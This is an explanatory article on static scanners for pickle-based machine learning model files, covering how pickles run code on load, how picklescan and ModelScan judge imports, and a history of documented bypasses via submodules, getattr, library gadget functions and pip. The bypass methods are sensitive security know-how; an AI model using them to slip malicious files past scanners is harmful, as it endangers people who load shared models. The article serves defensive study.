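# Static scanning of machine learning model files and how it is evaded

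## Why some model files can run code, and what a scanner looks for

A trained machine learning model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, plus a description of how they fit together. People share a trained model as a file or set of files, called a model artifact, and library code called a loader turns the artifact back into a working model. `torch.load`, from the machine learning library PyTorch, is a widely used loader. Some artifact formats hold only numbers and labels, but others also hold instructions that the loader carries out, which lets whoever wrote the file choose what code runs on the computer that loads it.

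Static scanning means checking whether a file is harmful by reading its bytes, without loading it or running any part of it. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, scans every file that users upload, and anyone can scan files themselves with open-source tools such as picklescan and ModelScan. Most of this effort goes into the pickle format.

### Why a model file would hold instructions

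*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into data-based and code-based ones. A data-based format, such as Safetensors, has a fixed layout, and the loader only copies values out of it. A code-based format, such as Python's built-in serialization format, pickle, contains steps for rebuilding objects. Other formats can also carry code, but *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

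Machine learning developers adopted pickle because it was convenient. *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that pickle comes with Python, so it needs no extra dependencies, and that it lets people stop and resume training and save objects of classes they define themselves. Pickle's designers could not foresee every such class, so pickle stores instructions for rebuilding each of these objects.

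A recipe usually has two parts, a callable (a Python function or class) and the arguments to call it with. A class can supply both through a method named `__reduce__`. On saving, Python writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file. On loading, Python imports the callable by that name and calls it. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose recipe names a function that reads weights from disk, which is a legitimate need for a model. But the format doesn't require a recipe to rebuild the intended object, so someone who writes the file by other means can put in any name.

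Python's developers have long acknowledged this risk. They removed the old safety checks in version 2.3 and wrote in source code comments that they had given up "any pretense that it might be safe" to load strangers' pickles. The *pickle* module's documentation now opens with a warning to unpickle only trusted data.

### The pickle machine

A pickle is a program that runs on an interpreter called the pickle machine. The machine executes the program's instructions, called opcodes, in order. It keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. Most opcodes put something on top of the stack or take something off. The memo stores objects by number, so one opcode can copy the top of the stack into it and another can fetch that object later. Without the memo, a list that contained the same object twice would load with two separate copies.

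The pickle machine has no loops, conditional branches or arithmetic. This makes scanning easier, because a pickle has a single path on which every opcode runs exactly once, so there is no need to work out which branches will run, as there is with an ordinary program. The difficulty comes from a few opcodes that can access Python code outside the machine.

The GLOBAL opcode imports a callable and pushes it onto the stack. The names of the module and the callable directly follow the opcode in the file. STACK_GLOBAL, added in version 4 of the pickle protocol, does the same but takes the two names from the stack. Those names may appear much earlier in the file or come from the memo, so a scanner has to track the stack to identify what the opcode will import. Importing is itself risky because Python runs a module's top-level code the first time it imports the module.

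REDUCE takes a tuple of arguments and a callable off the stack, calls the callable with those arguments and pushes the result. Similarly, NEWOBJ takes a tuple of arguments and a class off the stack, calls the class's `__new__` method with those arguments and pushes the new object.

BUILD alters an object already on the stack. If the object has a `__setstate__` method, BUILD calls it with whatever data the pickle supplies; otherwise, BUILD normally copies the data into the object's attributes. STOP ends the program and returns the object on top of the stack. Python ignores any bytes after STOP.

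Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* names only GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE as threatening opcodes, which fits the usual attack. Qin and colleagues give a longer list that includes NEWOBJ, BUILD, some older opcodes that create instances, and a family that imports through a numbered registry. They even include the opcodes that add items to lists and dictionaries, because the list or dictionary may belong to Python itself and not to the model. Most of these routes still begin with an import, which is why scanners focus so heavily on imported names.

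### A pickle that calls print

The listing below shows a complete pickle that prints a word when loaded. Python's `pickletools` module produces such listings without executing the pickle. From left to right, each line gives the opcode's position in bytes, the byte that encodes it, its name, and its argument, if it has one.

```
    0: \x80 PROTO      4
    2: \x95 FRAME      34
   11: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins'
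   21: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 0)
   22: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'print'
   29: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 1)
   30: \x93 STACK_GLOBAL
   31: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 2)
   32: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'hello'
   39: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 3)
   40: \x85 TUPLE1
   41: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 4)
   42: R    REDUCE
   43: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 5)
   44: .    STOP
```

PROTO gives the protocol version, and FRAME marks the next 34 bytes as one block so that the machine can fetch them together. Neither changes the stack. At byte 11 the machine pushes the string "builtins", the name of the module that holds Python's built-in functions, and at byte 22 it pushes "print". The MEMOIZE after each string copies it into the memo, in slots 0 and 1. Python writes MEMOIZE lines routinely, but a reader can skip all six in this pickle because it never fetches anything back from the memo.

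STACK_GLOBAL, at byte 30, takes both strings off the stack and replaces them with the function `print`, but does not call it. The machine then pushes the string "hello", and TUPLE1 wraps it in a one-element tuple, because REDUCE requires its arguments in a tuple. The stack now holds the function, with the tuple above it.

REDUCE, at byte 42, calls the function with the tuple, and "hello" appears on the screen. `print` returns None, Python's empty value, so REDUCE leaves None on the stack, and STOP returns it to the program that loaded the file.

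The call in this program runs during loading, so a user who inspects the loaded object afterwards is too late to stop it. The pickle could also have built a real model after the call. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a pickle that displays a harmless message and then loads the data the user wanted, intact.

A pickle can store a function's name but not its body, so an attacker can call only functions the victim has installed. This is a weak limit because Python has built-in functions that run text as code, and the text passed to them can be an entire program.

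### The archive around the pickle

Users rarely encounter a pickle on its own. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) says that `torch.save` has produced an uncompressed ZIP archive by default since version 1.6. Inside the archive, the file `data.pkl` holds the pickle, and the folder `data` holds the weights in files numbered from 0. Two small files record a version number and the order in which the computer stores a number's bytes.

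In PyTorch's source code, the saving code puts each block of raw numbers in the `data` folder and writes a short reference to it into the pickle. The reference contains the type of the numbers, the key of the file that holds them, the device they came from and how many there are. The weights of a large model take up gigabytes, but none of those bytes pass through the pickle machine, so a scanner can skip them and concentrate on `data.pkl`.

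A scanner cannot simply reject every `data.pkl` that contains an import. PyTorch's developers recommend saving only a "state dict", a dictionary from the names of a model's parts to their weights. This is about as simple as a PyTorch file gets, but its pickle still has to import and call certain functions and classes to rebuild the tensors, and it does so with the same opcodes that an attack can use.

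PyTorch model files can have other layouts besides the ZIP one. PyTorch's older format, which `torch.load` still accepts, is five pickles in a row followed by the raw numbers. A scanner that stopped after the first STOP opcode would read only the first of the five pickles. Another format, TorchScript, stores a model together with its program. As PyTorch's *TorchScript serialization* describes, its archives have a folder named `code` next to `data.pkl`, and when `torch.load` recognises one, it passes the file to a different loader. The file extensions `.pt` and `.pth` are only conventions and don't show which format a file uses.

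### How common pickle still is

Pickle is still common in popular Hugging Face repositories, although Safetensors has existed since September 2022. Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle drew more than 400 million downloads a month. Those that offered both pickle and Safetensors drew another 1.7 billion, though download counts don't show which file users loaded.

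Qin and colleagues report a much lower figure. They found pickle in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The first study counted popular repositories of any age, so the gap does not mean that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year.

The methods also differ slightly. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, while Qin and colleagues started from extensions and then checked the doubtful cases, which removed 580 of 10,125 suspected files. A correction of that size would explain little of the gap. Most likely, developers of new models have largely moved to other formats, while many older pickle files remain in circulation. Even among the new repositories, one pickle-based model published by OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month.

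### The attacker, the errors and soundness

Static scanning is meant to protect a user who downloads a model file that a stranger has uploaded and opens it with the normal loader. The stranger controls every byte of the file, and code in it runs with the user's permissions. Researchers cited by Kellas and colleagues have found models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or opened a remote connection to the victim's machine. The stranger can also test a file against an open-source scanner before uploading it. ReversingLabs, a software security company, found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe.

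Weights that make a model behave badly are a separate problem. A scanner of this kind would be right to pass a file that contains a sabotaged model but no executable content.

Other defenses include dynamic analysis, which loads the file in isolation and monitors what happens, and restricted loading, which blocks any callable that is not on an approved list. *SafePickle* (2026) notes that restricted loading still requires the user to load a file that may be harmful and may get around the restrictions. A static scanner does not need to execute the pickle, so it can produce a result before the user takes any risk.

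A scanner can flag a harmless file, which is a false positive, or pass a malicious one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious files passed. Because malicious uploads are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false warnings than correct ones. If 10 files in 10,000 are malicious, and a scanner catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the rest, about 100 of its roughly 110 warnings are false.

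A sound scanner never passes a malicious file, however many harmless files it rejects. A false negative rate of zero on a test collection doesn't prove that a scanner is sound, because soundness covers every possible file, including those nobody has written yet. A scanner that rejects everything is sound but useless, so people want a sound scanner that still passes most ordinary models. Soundness also depends on the loader, because the same bytes can be harmless to one program and dangerous to another that unpacks them differently.

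### Find, read, judge, tell

According to Qin and colleagues, the loader locates the pickles inside the artifact, the pickle machine interprets them, and the resulting objects form the model. A scanner has to retrace the first two steps without running anything, then do two jobs that a loader doesn't have.

A scanner first finds the executable content by opening the same archives the loader would open and picking out the same pickles. It then decodes the bytes into opcodes and works out which callables each pickle would import and what it would do with them. If the scanner makes a mistake in either step, it analyzes a different program from the one the loader would run.

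The scanner then has to decide whether what it found is acceptable. In the example above, that is the combination of the names "builtins" and "print" with the argument "hello". Many scanners use a blocklist, which names the callables to treat as dangerous and lets all others pass. Some use an allowlist, which names the callables to accept and rejects all others. The scanner also needs a rule for files it cannot finish analysing. It can fail open and let them pass, or fail closed and reject them.

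Last, the scanner reports its result to the user, and the wording matters. When Fickling, an analysis tool from Trail of Bits, finds nothing wrong with a pickle, it warns that the file "may still be unsafe". A green tick next to the file name would be based on the same evidence, but users could take it to mean that the file is safe.

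## How picklescan and ModelScan decide that a pickle is dangerous

picklescan and ModelScan are free command-line programs that judge a pickle by the names of the callables it imports. A developer known on GitHub as mmaitre314 wrote picklescan, and Hugging Face uses it to scan pickle-based models. The project's page on the Python Package Index, picklescan's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, showed version 1.0.4 in June 2026. Its reading list runs from a 2011 Black Hat talk on exploiting pickles to several pieces from 2022, so the tool grew out of a decade of published attacks.

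ModelScan comes from the security company Protect AI. According to its README, reproduced in Socket's *ModelScan*, it is licensed under Apache 2.0 and scans several model formats, including pickle. *ModelScan Systemic Denylist Gap*, a report posted on Hugging Face, examined version 0.8.8. ModelScan and picklescan read a pickle in almost the same way and differ mainly in how they classify what they find.

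### Reading the imports without running them

Both tools decode the opcodes with `pickletools`, the Python module that produced the listing of the `print` pickle. The pseudocode below follows picklescan's source code but omits error handling.

```
function scan(data):
    imports = empty set
    memo    = empty table

    for each pickle in data:
        for each opcode in the pickle, in order:
            if opcode writes to the memo:
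                memo[slot] = argument of the previous opcode

            if opcode is GLOBAL or INST:
                add the (module, name) stored with it to imports

            if opcode is STACK_GLOBAL:
                search backwards for two values, skipping memo writes:
                    a string       -> use it
                    a memo read    -> use memo[slot]
                    anything else  -> use "unknown"
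                name   = first value found
                module = second value found
                add (module, name) to imports

    for each (module, name) in imports:
        if either is "unknown":          report DANGEROUS
        else if it is on the blocklist:  report DANGEROUS
        else if it is on the allowlist:  report INNOCUOUS
        else:                            report SUSPICIOUS
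```

The outer loop continues past the first STOP opcode, so the scanner reads all five pickles in PyTorch's older format.

The pseudocode doesn't check for REDUCE, the opcode that calls a function. For the `print` pickle, the scanner would collect only the pair "builtins" and "print" and discard the argument "hello". It would report the same result if the pickle imported `print` and never called it. Checking only names keeps the scanner simple and fast, and the names are informative because almost every attack has to import something. But the scanner has to judge a callable without knowing what the pickle does with it.

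*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that static pickle scanners generally disassemble the file, collect its imports and compare them with a list that the scanner's developers compiled in advance.

### Why STACK_GLOBAL takes more work

A scanner can copy the module and function names for GLOBAL from the bytes after the opcode, but for STACK_GLOBAL it has to search backwards for them. In the `print` pickle, it starts at byte 30, skips the MEMOIZE at byte 29, finds "print" at byte 22, skips another MEMOIZE and finds "builtins" at byte 11. The string nearest to STACK_GLOBAL is the function's name because the machine pushed the module's name first.

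In real models, a pickle that imports five classes from one module usually stores the module's name once and fetches it from the memo after that. The backward search then finds an opcode that contains only a slot number, so the scanner needs its own copy of the memo to look up the name. picklescan gained this ability in stages. According to the changelog in Safety's *Picklescan*, version 0.0.10 added support for PUT, an older family of opcodes that write to the memo, and version 0.0.12 added support for INST, an older opcode that imports a class and creates an instance in one step.

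Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found the same backward search in both tools. A full simulation would maintain a stack and track which two objects were on top, whereas the search just takes the two values most recently pushed. These are the same in the pickles Python writes, but an attacker can write a pickle by hand and put other opcodes in between. When the search reaches an unexpected opcode, the scanner records the name as "unknown" and reports the import as dangerous. The shortcut has still caused a bug in both tools, where the search left out the first opcode of the file, according to OSV's *Picklescan has pickle parsing logic flaw*.

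### What is on the lists

picklescan's blocklist is a Python dictionary called `_unsafe_globals`. Each key is a module. The value is either an asterisk, which covers everything in the module, or a set of individual functions. Version 1.0.3 had about 60 entries, according to Averlon's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist*, a security advisory from March 2026 ("RCE" stands for remote code execution).

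picklescan lists a whole module as dangerous only when harmless models need nothing from it. It lists all of `subprocess`, which starts other programs, because a model has no reason to import it. Ordinary pickles import harmless types such as `set` from `builtins`, so the entry for that module names only particular functions, including `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code. Similarly, listing all of `torch` would flag every PyTorch model, so picklescan's maintainer has to pick out the harmful functions inside it one at a time.

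Many of the entries can start programs or run text as code. Others delete and copy files or open network connections, and some are debuggers, which can execute commands. The list also includes `pickle` itself, since a pickle that loads a second pickle from a string would hide the second one's imports from the scanner. A smaller group of functions fetches attributes from objects, and `getattr` is the most troublesome of these.

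Some callables need more than one entry because they go by several names. Python 2 called the built-in module `__builtin__`, and pickles in older versions of the protocol, including PyTorch's default, still use that name, which the loader translates to `builtins`. In the example in picklescan's README, the warning for a model that imports `eval` reads `'__builtin__ eval'`. A pickle made on Linux refers to the functions of `os` by the name of the module that defines them, `posix`, and one made on Windows uses `nt`, so a list that named only `os` would miss most real uses of these functions.

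picklescan also has an allowlist, `_safe_globals`, which covers things that almost every PyTorch model imports, such as the function that rebuilds a tensor. An import on neither list gets the label "suspicious". `print` is an example. For this reason, Qin and colleagues call picklescan a hybrid of a blocklist and an allowlist.

In practice picklescan behaves more like a blocklist, because its allowlist affects how an import is labelled but not which files pass. The summary at the end of a scan counts dangerous imports and infected files, and Averlon points out that picklescan does not count suspicious imports as issues. The program exits with code 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A company that runs picklescan automatically and checks only the exit code will therefore accept a file whose imports are all suspicious.

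That leaves the decision to the user. Liu and colleagues object that most people who download models don't know enough about security to make it. This seems right, although treating every unlisted import as dangerous would be impractical. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle-based files that came from popular new repositories and had a Hugging Face scan result. The site had labelled 2,998 of them, about a third, "caution".

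ModelScan's settings file sorts blocklist entries by severity, from low to critical. Modules that can run code or start programs are critical, and modules that only make network connections, such as the one that opens a web browser, are high. The low and medium levels contain no pickle entries by default. ModelScan has no middle label for imports missing from the list and raises no issue for them. This makes its reports shorter, but users cannot tell from them whether a pickle has many unfamiliar imports or none. Users can add entries without waiting for a new release by supplying their own settings file.

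| | picklescan | ModelScan |
|---|---|---|
| Import on the blocklist | Dangerous | Low, medium, high or critical |
| Import on the allowlist | Innocuous | No allowlist |
| Import on neither list | Suspicious, not counted as an issue | No issue raised |
| Import whose name the scanner cannot recover | Dangerous | Critical |

### How submodules slipped past an exact match

Python modules can contain submodules. For example, `asyncio`, a standard module for running tasks concurrently, contains `asyncio.unix_events`. picklescan listed all of `asyncio` as dangerous because the module can start other programs, but until version 0.0.31 it didn't recognise an import from `asyncio.unix_events` as dangerous.

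The fault was in a single line of code that looked up the imported module's name in the dictionary. The lookup required an exact match, so the submodule `asyncio.unix_events` did not match the entry for `asyncio`. The asterisk therefore covered every function directly in `asyncio` but none in its submodules.

The software company JFrog reported the flaw, CVE-2025-10157, and its *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) credits David Cohen with the discovery. In the test described there, picklescan found the import and printed it, but labelled it "suspicious". JFrog had used an option that lists every import. A careful user who did the same could have noticed this one, but would have had to pick it out from harmless imports with the same label. An automatic check would have let the file through.

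GCVE's *PickleScan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check Using Submodule Imports* (2025) records two severity scores for this bypass, 9.3 out of 10 from JFrog and 7.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The two used different versions of the scoring system. JFrog also assumed an attack over the network that requires nothing of the victim, while the database assumed that the victim has to do something. The database's assumption is closer to how these attacks work, since someone has to load the file.

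The fix in version 0.0.31 also checks whether an import comes from a submodule of a listed module, according to Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch. Every whole-module entry therefore covers all of that module's submodules, including any harmless ones. This is a reasonable trade-off for modules that models rarely need.

Miggo later found that the first repair was incomplete because the new check skipped packages between the full module name and the top-level package. If the list named `a.b` and a pickle imported something from `a.b.c`, the scanner looked up `a.b.c` and then `a`, but not `a.b`. In the reported case the top-level package was NumPy, a numerical library that many harmless models import from, so the maintainer could not solve the problem by listing all of NumPy. A further patch made picklescan check every parent package in turn.

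Even a correct check on parent modules relies on a function's import name to show where the function comes from. That name can mislead, because a Python module that imports another keeps a reference to it, so code can reach the second module through the first. Kellas and colleagues built a pickle that imported a function from `os`, which ModelScan blocks, through a PyTorch module that had imported `os`. ModelScan compared the PyTorch module's name with its blocklist, found no match and passed the file.

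### The getattr dilemma

`getattr` is a built-in Python function that takes an object and the name of an attribute, given as text, and returns that attribute. For example, `getattr("hello", "upper")` returns the method that converts "hello" to capitals. Python programmers use it often.

Both picklescan and ModelScan include `getattr` on their blocklists because it lets a pickle obtain a function without importing it. The scanners look for dangerous names among a pickle's imports and discard arguments. An attacker can therefore write a pickle that imports a harmless object and then fetches attributes from it until it reaches the function the attacker wants. That function's name appears in the file only as an argument, so the scanners miss it. If `getattr` passed without a warning, an attacker could get around almost any other entry on the blocklist.

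Harmless models also need `getattr`. Ultralytics publishes a widely used version of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Qin and colleagues found that the pickle of one of these models, YOLO11, uses `getattr` to retrieve the `forward` method of the part that detects objects. The developers may not have written this call themselves. When Python saves a method that belongs to a particular object, it stores a call to `getattr` with the object and the method's name so that it can get the method back later. Another harmless model in the same study used `getattr` to look up fixed settings from its training run.

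The resulting false alarms make up most of the serious warnings on popular models. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result from Hugging Face, 21 were labelled "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, flagged because of `getattr`. picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling, the analysis tool from Trail of Bits, all flagged every one. These files came from repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, where malicious files are probably rarer than elsewhere on the site, so the result doesn't mean that an "unsafe" label is always wrong. But somebody who uses YOLO models will see the label often enough to start ignoring it.

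No single label works for every use of `getattr`. If the scanner reports it as dangerous, harmless YOLO models get flagged, and if the scanner lets it pass, attackers can use it to get around the rest of the list. picklescan's "suspicious" label would avoid the red warning, but an automatic check would treat that as a pass. JFrog's *Pickle-based model using getattr maliciously* acknowledges that many scanners treat a basic Python function as malicious. To tell harmless uses from malicious ones, a scanner needs the arguments to `getattr`, which it can only use by following what the pickle does after the import.

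### The case for a blocklist and the case against

A blocklist's main advantage is that it doesn't flag most models, because a typical model imports nothing on the list outside special cases like `getattr`. In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless models it could scan, compared with 99.5% for Fickling, whose default allowlist accepts only a few built-in names.

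It also spares the scanner's developers from having to know every machine learning library. Python has fairly few functions that are dangerous in themselves, but there is no natural limit to the number of harmless callables, since each library defines its own and researchers add custom classes to their models. Liu and colleagues consider a single allowlist for all libraries impractical because the libraries keep changing independently of one another.

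JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that if a strict allowlist keeps rejecting models that work, developers miss deadlines and start to bypass the scanner or switch it off. JFrog concludes that a blocklist is the better compromise as long as a dedicated research team maintains it. JFrog has an interest in this conclusion because it employs such a team and sells the resulting scanner, but the point about developers is plausible.

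The main weakness of a blocklist, as the same article acknowledges, is that it cannot catch an attack nobody has thought of yet. The short list of dangerous functions is also less complete than it looks, because many ordinary library functions call one of them internally. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can use such a function, known as a gadget, in place of the one on the list. Pradhan and colleagues note that more than a hundred packages on the Python Package Index can execute code, though an attacker can use only those the victim has installed.

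Fixes always come after someone finds a gap. Under picklescan's instructions for contributors, someone first reports a callable that the scanner missed. The contributor then creates a sample pickle that uses it, adds a test, confirms that the test fails, and adds the callable to the scanner's list. The tests keep old gaps from reopening but don't help with gaps that nobody has reported. Fixes also take time. JFrog reported the submodule flaw on June 29, 2025, and the fixed version came out 65 days later, on September 2. Anyone who didn't upgrade remained exposed after that.

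Averlon's advisory calls blocklisting fundamentally flawed because people can find new functions faster than the maintainer can block them. It recommends that picklescan reject everything outside an allowlist. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents a version of Fickling that already takes this approach, enforcing an allowlist of imports when a program loads a pickle.

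When an allowlist lacks an entry, a working model fails the check and its user complains, probably the same day, whereas an attacker may be the first to notice a gap in a blocklist because it causes no visible failure. This favours an allowlist wherever someone can keep it complete, as a company that loads models from two or three libraries probably can. Hugging Face accepts models from anyone, built with any library, so rejecting every unfamiliar import would block a large share of harmless uploads.

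## Dangerous functions that the blocklist does not name

A blocklist catches a function by its name, so it fails when a function with another name does the same job. Suppose a scanner's blocklist had a single entry, `print`, and the victim had installed a library containing these two functions:

```python
def show_title(text):
    line = text.upper()
    print(line)

def show_version():
    print("version 1.0")
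```

A pickle that imports `show_title` and calls it with the word "hello" prints "HELLO" when it loads. The scanner finds only the name `show_title`, which is not on its list, and passes the file. The pickle doesn't contain the name `print` because the call to it is in the library's source code, which is already on the victim's computer. `show_version` also calls `print`, but it is no use to an attacker because the caller can't change what it prints.

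`show_title` is a gadget. Real gadgets look much like it, except that they pass the caller's input to something like `eval`. Profilers and debuggers contain such functions because they have to run whatever code a programmer gives them, and NumPy includes a tool that evaluates expressions it finds in Fortran programs. These functions work as intended, so the library's developers have little reason to remove them.

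Adding `show_title` to the blocklist would not be enough, because some other function might call `show_title`. A complete list would have to include every function that passes its input, through any number of steps, to something dangerous. That set is finite on a single computer, but the scanner's developers don't know which libraries each victim has installed, and any new library release can enlarge the set.

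### Attack gadgets and helpers

Liu and colleagues divide gadgets into two kinds. An attack gadget does harm directly. It must be missing from the scanner's blocklist, be callable from outside its library, and pass attacker-controlled arguments to a risky function. A helper gadget fetches an attribute from an object, as `getattr` does, and does no harm by itself.

Many attack gadgets are methods of classes, and a pickle may have to fetch the method before it can call it. `getattr` would do this, but scanners block it, so attackers need helper functions that imitate it. Leaving a helper off the blocklist is therefore worse than leaving off an attack gadget, since one helper can give access to many methods. Harmless models need `getattr` itself, but few are likely to need an obscure function that imitates it, so blocking helpers would probably cause few false alarms.

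Kellas and colleagues built two demonstration pickles that ModelScan passed. One wrote to a file using `pathlib`, a standard module for handling file paths, instead of Python's built-in functions for writing files. The other, described earlier, imported a blocked function from `os` through a PyTorch module. This second method lets an attacker call a function that the blocklist names by importing it through a module that the list omits.

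The maintainer can catch the `pathlib` pickle by adding an entry to the blocklist. That doesn't work for the `os` pickle, because the function is already on the list and the scanner has to resolve the longer name to it. Searching for `os` anywhere in the name would have caught this pickle, but it would miss one that uses a module that imports `os` under a different name. To catch that, the scanner would have to examine the library's source code.

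Kellas and colleagues also tried ModelTracer, which loads a model and monitors what the model does. ModelTracer missed the `pathlib` pickle because it doesn't treat writing a file as malicious. It caught the `os` pickle, but only after the blocked function had run.

### Finding gadgets automatically

Python's standard library and popular packages contain tens of thousands of functions, too many to check by hand, so Liu and colleagues automated the search for dangerous ones with a system called PickleCloak. They ran it on the standard library, NumPy, the algebra package SymPy and the data-analysis package Pandas. They chose packages that a victim probably already has; installing PyTorch, for example, also installs NumPy and SymPy.

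PickleCloak first draws a graph for each function, showing which values influence which. An assignment adds an arrow from each variable on its right-hand side to each variable on its left. A call adds an arrow from each variable in its arguments to the function that receives them. For `show_title`, the graph is:

```
text  →  line  →  print
```

PickleCloak would keep `show_title` as a candidate because the path runs from the function's parameter to the dangerous call. It would discard `show_version`, whose graph has no such path.

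Across the four sources, about 1,800 functions called something risky, and this filter kept 447 of them. Liu and colleagues checked 150 of these candidates by hand and found a real path in every one. They also checked 150 discarded functions and found that 8 might be exploitable. The filter had typically missed these because the data passed through an object's fields and not directly from one variable to the next. At that rate, the filter discarded roughly 70 such functions, so the study probably undercounts the gadgets in these libraries.

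PickleCloak then gave each candidate's source code and data path to DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable language model, to generate a call that misused the function. It rejected calls that openly used forbidden names, ran the others and checked for a sign of success, such as a new empty file. If a call failed, PickleCloak sent the model the error message for another attempt. It also replaced `getattr` with a helper in calls that relied on it.

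This produced 108 calls that passed the automatic test, and the researchers confirmed 104 of them by hand. They recovered another 16 gadgets from failed attempts. They found 13 more by considering dangerous functions that the filter did not cover, some of them wrappers around other wrappers. The total was 133, made up of 129 attack gadgets and 4 helpers. About half could run arbitrary code, and most of the rest could read or write files.

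Liu and colleagues put each gadget into a plain pickle so that problems with unpacking archives, which they studied separately, would not affect the result. picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and Hugging Face's own version of picklescan missed all or nearly all of the 133 gadgets. The online scanner that Protect AI runs for Hugging Face did best but still missed 89%.

The researchers were looking for functions that the lists omitted, so these figures were bound to be high and do not measure how often scanners miss malicious files in general. The finding that four common code collections contained so many of these functions is more informative.

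The figure for Hugging Face's scanner also depends on what counts as a miss. That scanner shows users every import and marks unfamiliar ones for attention, so it displayed the gadgets' names. Liu and colleagues still count this as a bypass. They argue that many of the names look harmless and that people who keep seeing warnings on good models eventually stop reading the list. That seems fair for most users, but a security specialist who inspected the imports might well notice a debugging function in a language model.

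### What automation changes for the maintainer

An attacker needs only one gadget that works on the victim's computer, while the maintainer has to find all of them. This was already true when people searched by hand, but automation makes new gadgets much easier to find. If a maintainer blocks ten gadgets, an attacker with a tool like PickleCloak still has more than a hundred and can run the tool on another library. The study used DeepSeek-V3, which is well behind the language models available in late 2026, so repeating it with a newer model would probably turn up more gadgets.

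The maintainer can also run the tool on the same libraries and would find largely the same names, which could all go on the blocklist at once. The attacker's advantage is therefore smaller than one might infer from the bypass rates. But the attacker needs only one neglected library, while the maintainer has to cover every library that a victim might have and then wait for users to upgrade.

A longer blocklist risks more false alarms. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, point out that the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on its arguments and what it does when it runs. Some of the 133 gadgets are the usual ways to read a data file. A blocklist that named every function that can open a file would probably flag models that open files for good reasons, just as listing `getattr` already causes YOLO models to be flagged.

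### From pip to the records of July 2026

picklescan's published advisories show how this contest has gone in practice. One of the early ones, CVE-2025-1716, concerns pip, the program that installs Python packages. (A CVE number identifies an entry in an international catalogue of software flaws.) Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* explains that a pickle could call pip and make it install a malicious package, whose code would then run on the victim's computer. The package could be on a public site such as GitHub, so the model file didn't need to contain any of the harmful code. Even a scanner that read the arguments would have found little more than an instruction to install a package.

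picklescan missed this because its blocklist did not include pip. Sonatype, the software security company that found the flaw, classified it as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs and rated it 5.3 out of 10. The maintainer added pip in version 0.0.21, which came out on February 26, 2025, according to the release dates in Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities*.

GitLab's *Picklescan failed to detect to some unsafe global function in Numpy library* (April 2025) described NumPy functions that indirectly call `exec`. The blocklist mainly covered functions that execute code, so it also missed ways to steal data without running code. For example, the `ssl` module, which handles encrypted connections, has a function that fetches a server's certificate. The function first looks up the server's name, and a pickle could hide stolen data in that name. releasealert.dev's *mmaitre314/picklescan CVE History*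 records this flaw, which version 0.0.25 fixed, and another that lasted until version 0.0.35, in which a pickle combined a function that reads files with one that opens web addresses.

For some modules, the blocklist named only some of the dangerous functions. In December 2025, GitLab reported two omitted helpers, one that finds a module from its name and another that calls a method on an object. Together they could do the same thing as a blocked function. CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, records that the fix replaced the individual function names with an asterisk that covers the whole module.

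Version 0.0.33 fixed this on December 26. According to vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, that fix did not cover `_operator`, a lower-level module that also provides one of the helpers from Python's `operator` module. Version 0.0.34 covered it a day later.

Version 0.0.33 also closed a gap exposed by a hacking contest. OSV's *Picklescan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check using pty.spawn* (2026) describes a HeroCTF 2025 challenge in which players had to get a pickle past the latest versions of both picklescan and Fickling. The organisers had in mind one unlisted function, which picklescan labelled "suspicious" rather than "dangerous", but some players found other solutions. The suggested patch added one line to the blocklist, which would have stopped the intended solution but not necessarily the others.

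Version 1.0.4, released on March 2, 2026, closed the most serious gap. Python's standard library has a function that takes a name as text and returns the object with that name. For example, it turns "builtins.print" into `print`. A pickle could use it to obtain anything on the blocklist, while the scanner found only this function's name among the imports. GitLab rates the flaw 10 out of 10 in severity.

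Version 1.0.4 also blocked eight functions, in at least seven standard modules, that could run commands. Liu and colleagues had listed functions from two of those modules in an August 2025 paper. Anyone who read the paper when it came out therefore had about six months to use those functions before they were blocked.

Many CVE records for picklescan appeared in the summer of 2026, but most describe old gaps. vuln.today lists 24 from June 30 and July 4, all about callables that the blocklist had missed. The table groups them by the picklescan version that fixed each gap.

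| Fixed in version | Version released | CVE records from June 30 and July 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.25 | April 6, 2025 | 1 |
| 0.0.28 | August 22, 2025 | 5 |
| 0.0.29 | August 26, 2025 | 6 |
| 0.0.30 | August 26, 2025 | 6 |
| 0.0.33 | December 26, 2025 | 4 |
| 0.0.34 | December 27, 2025 | 2 |

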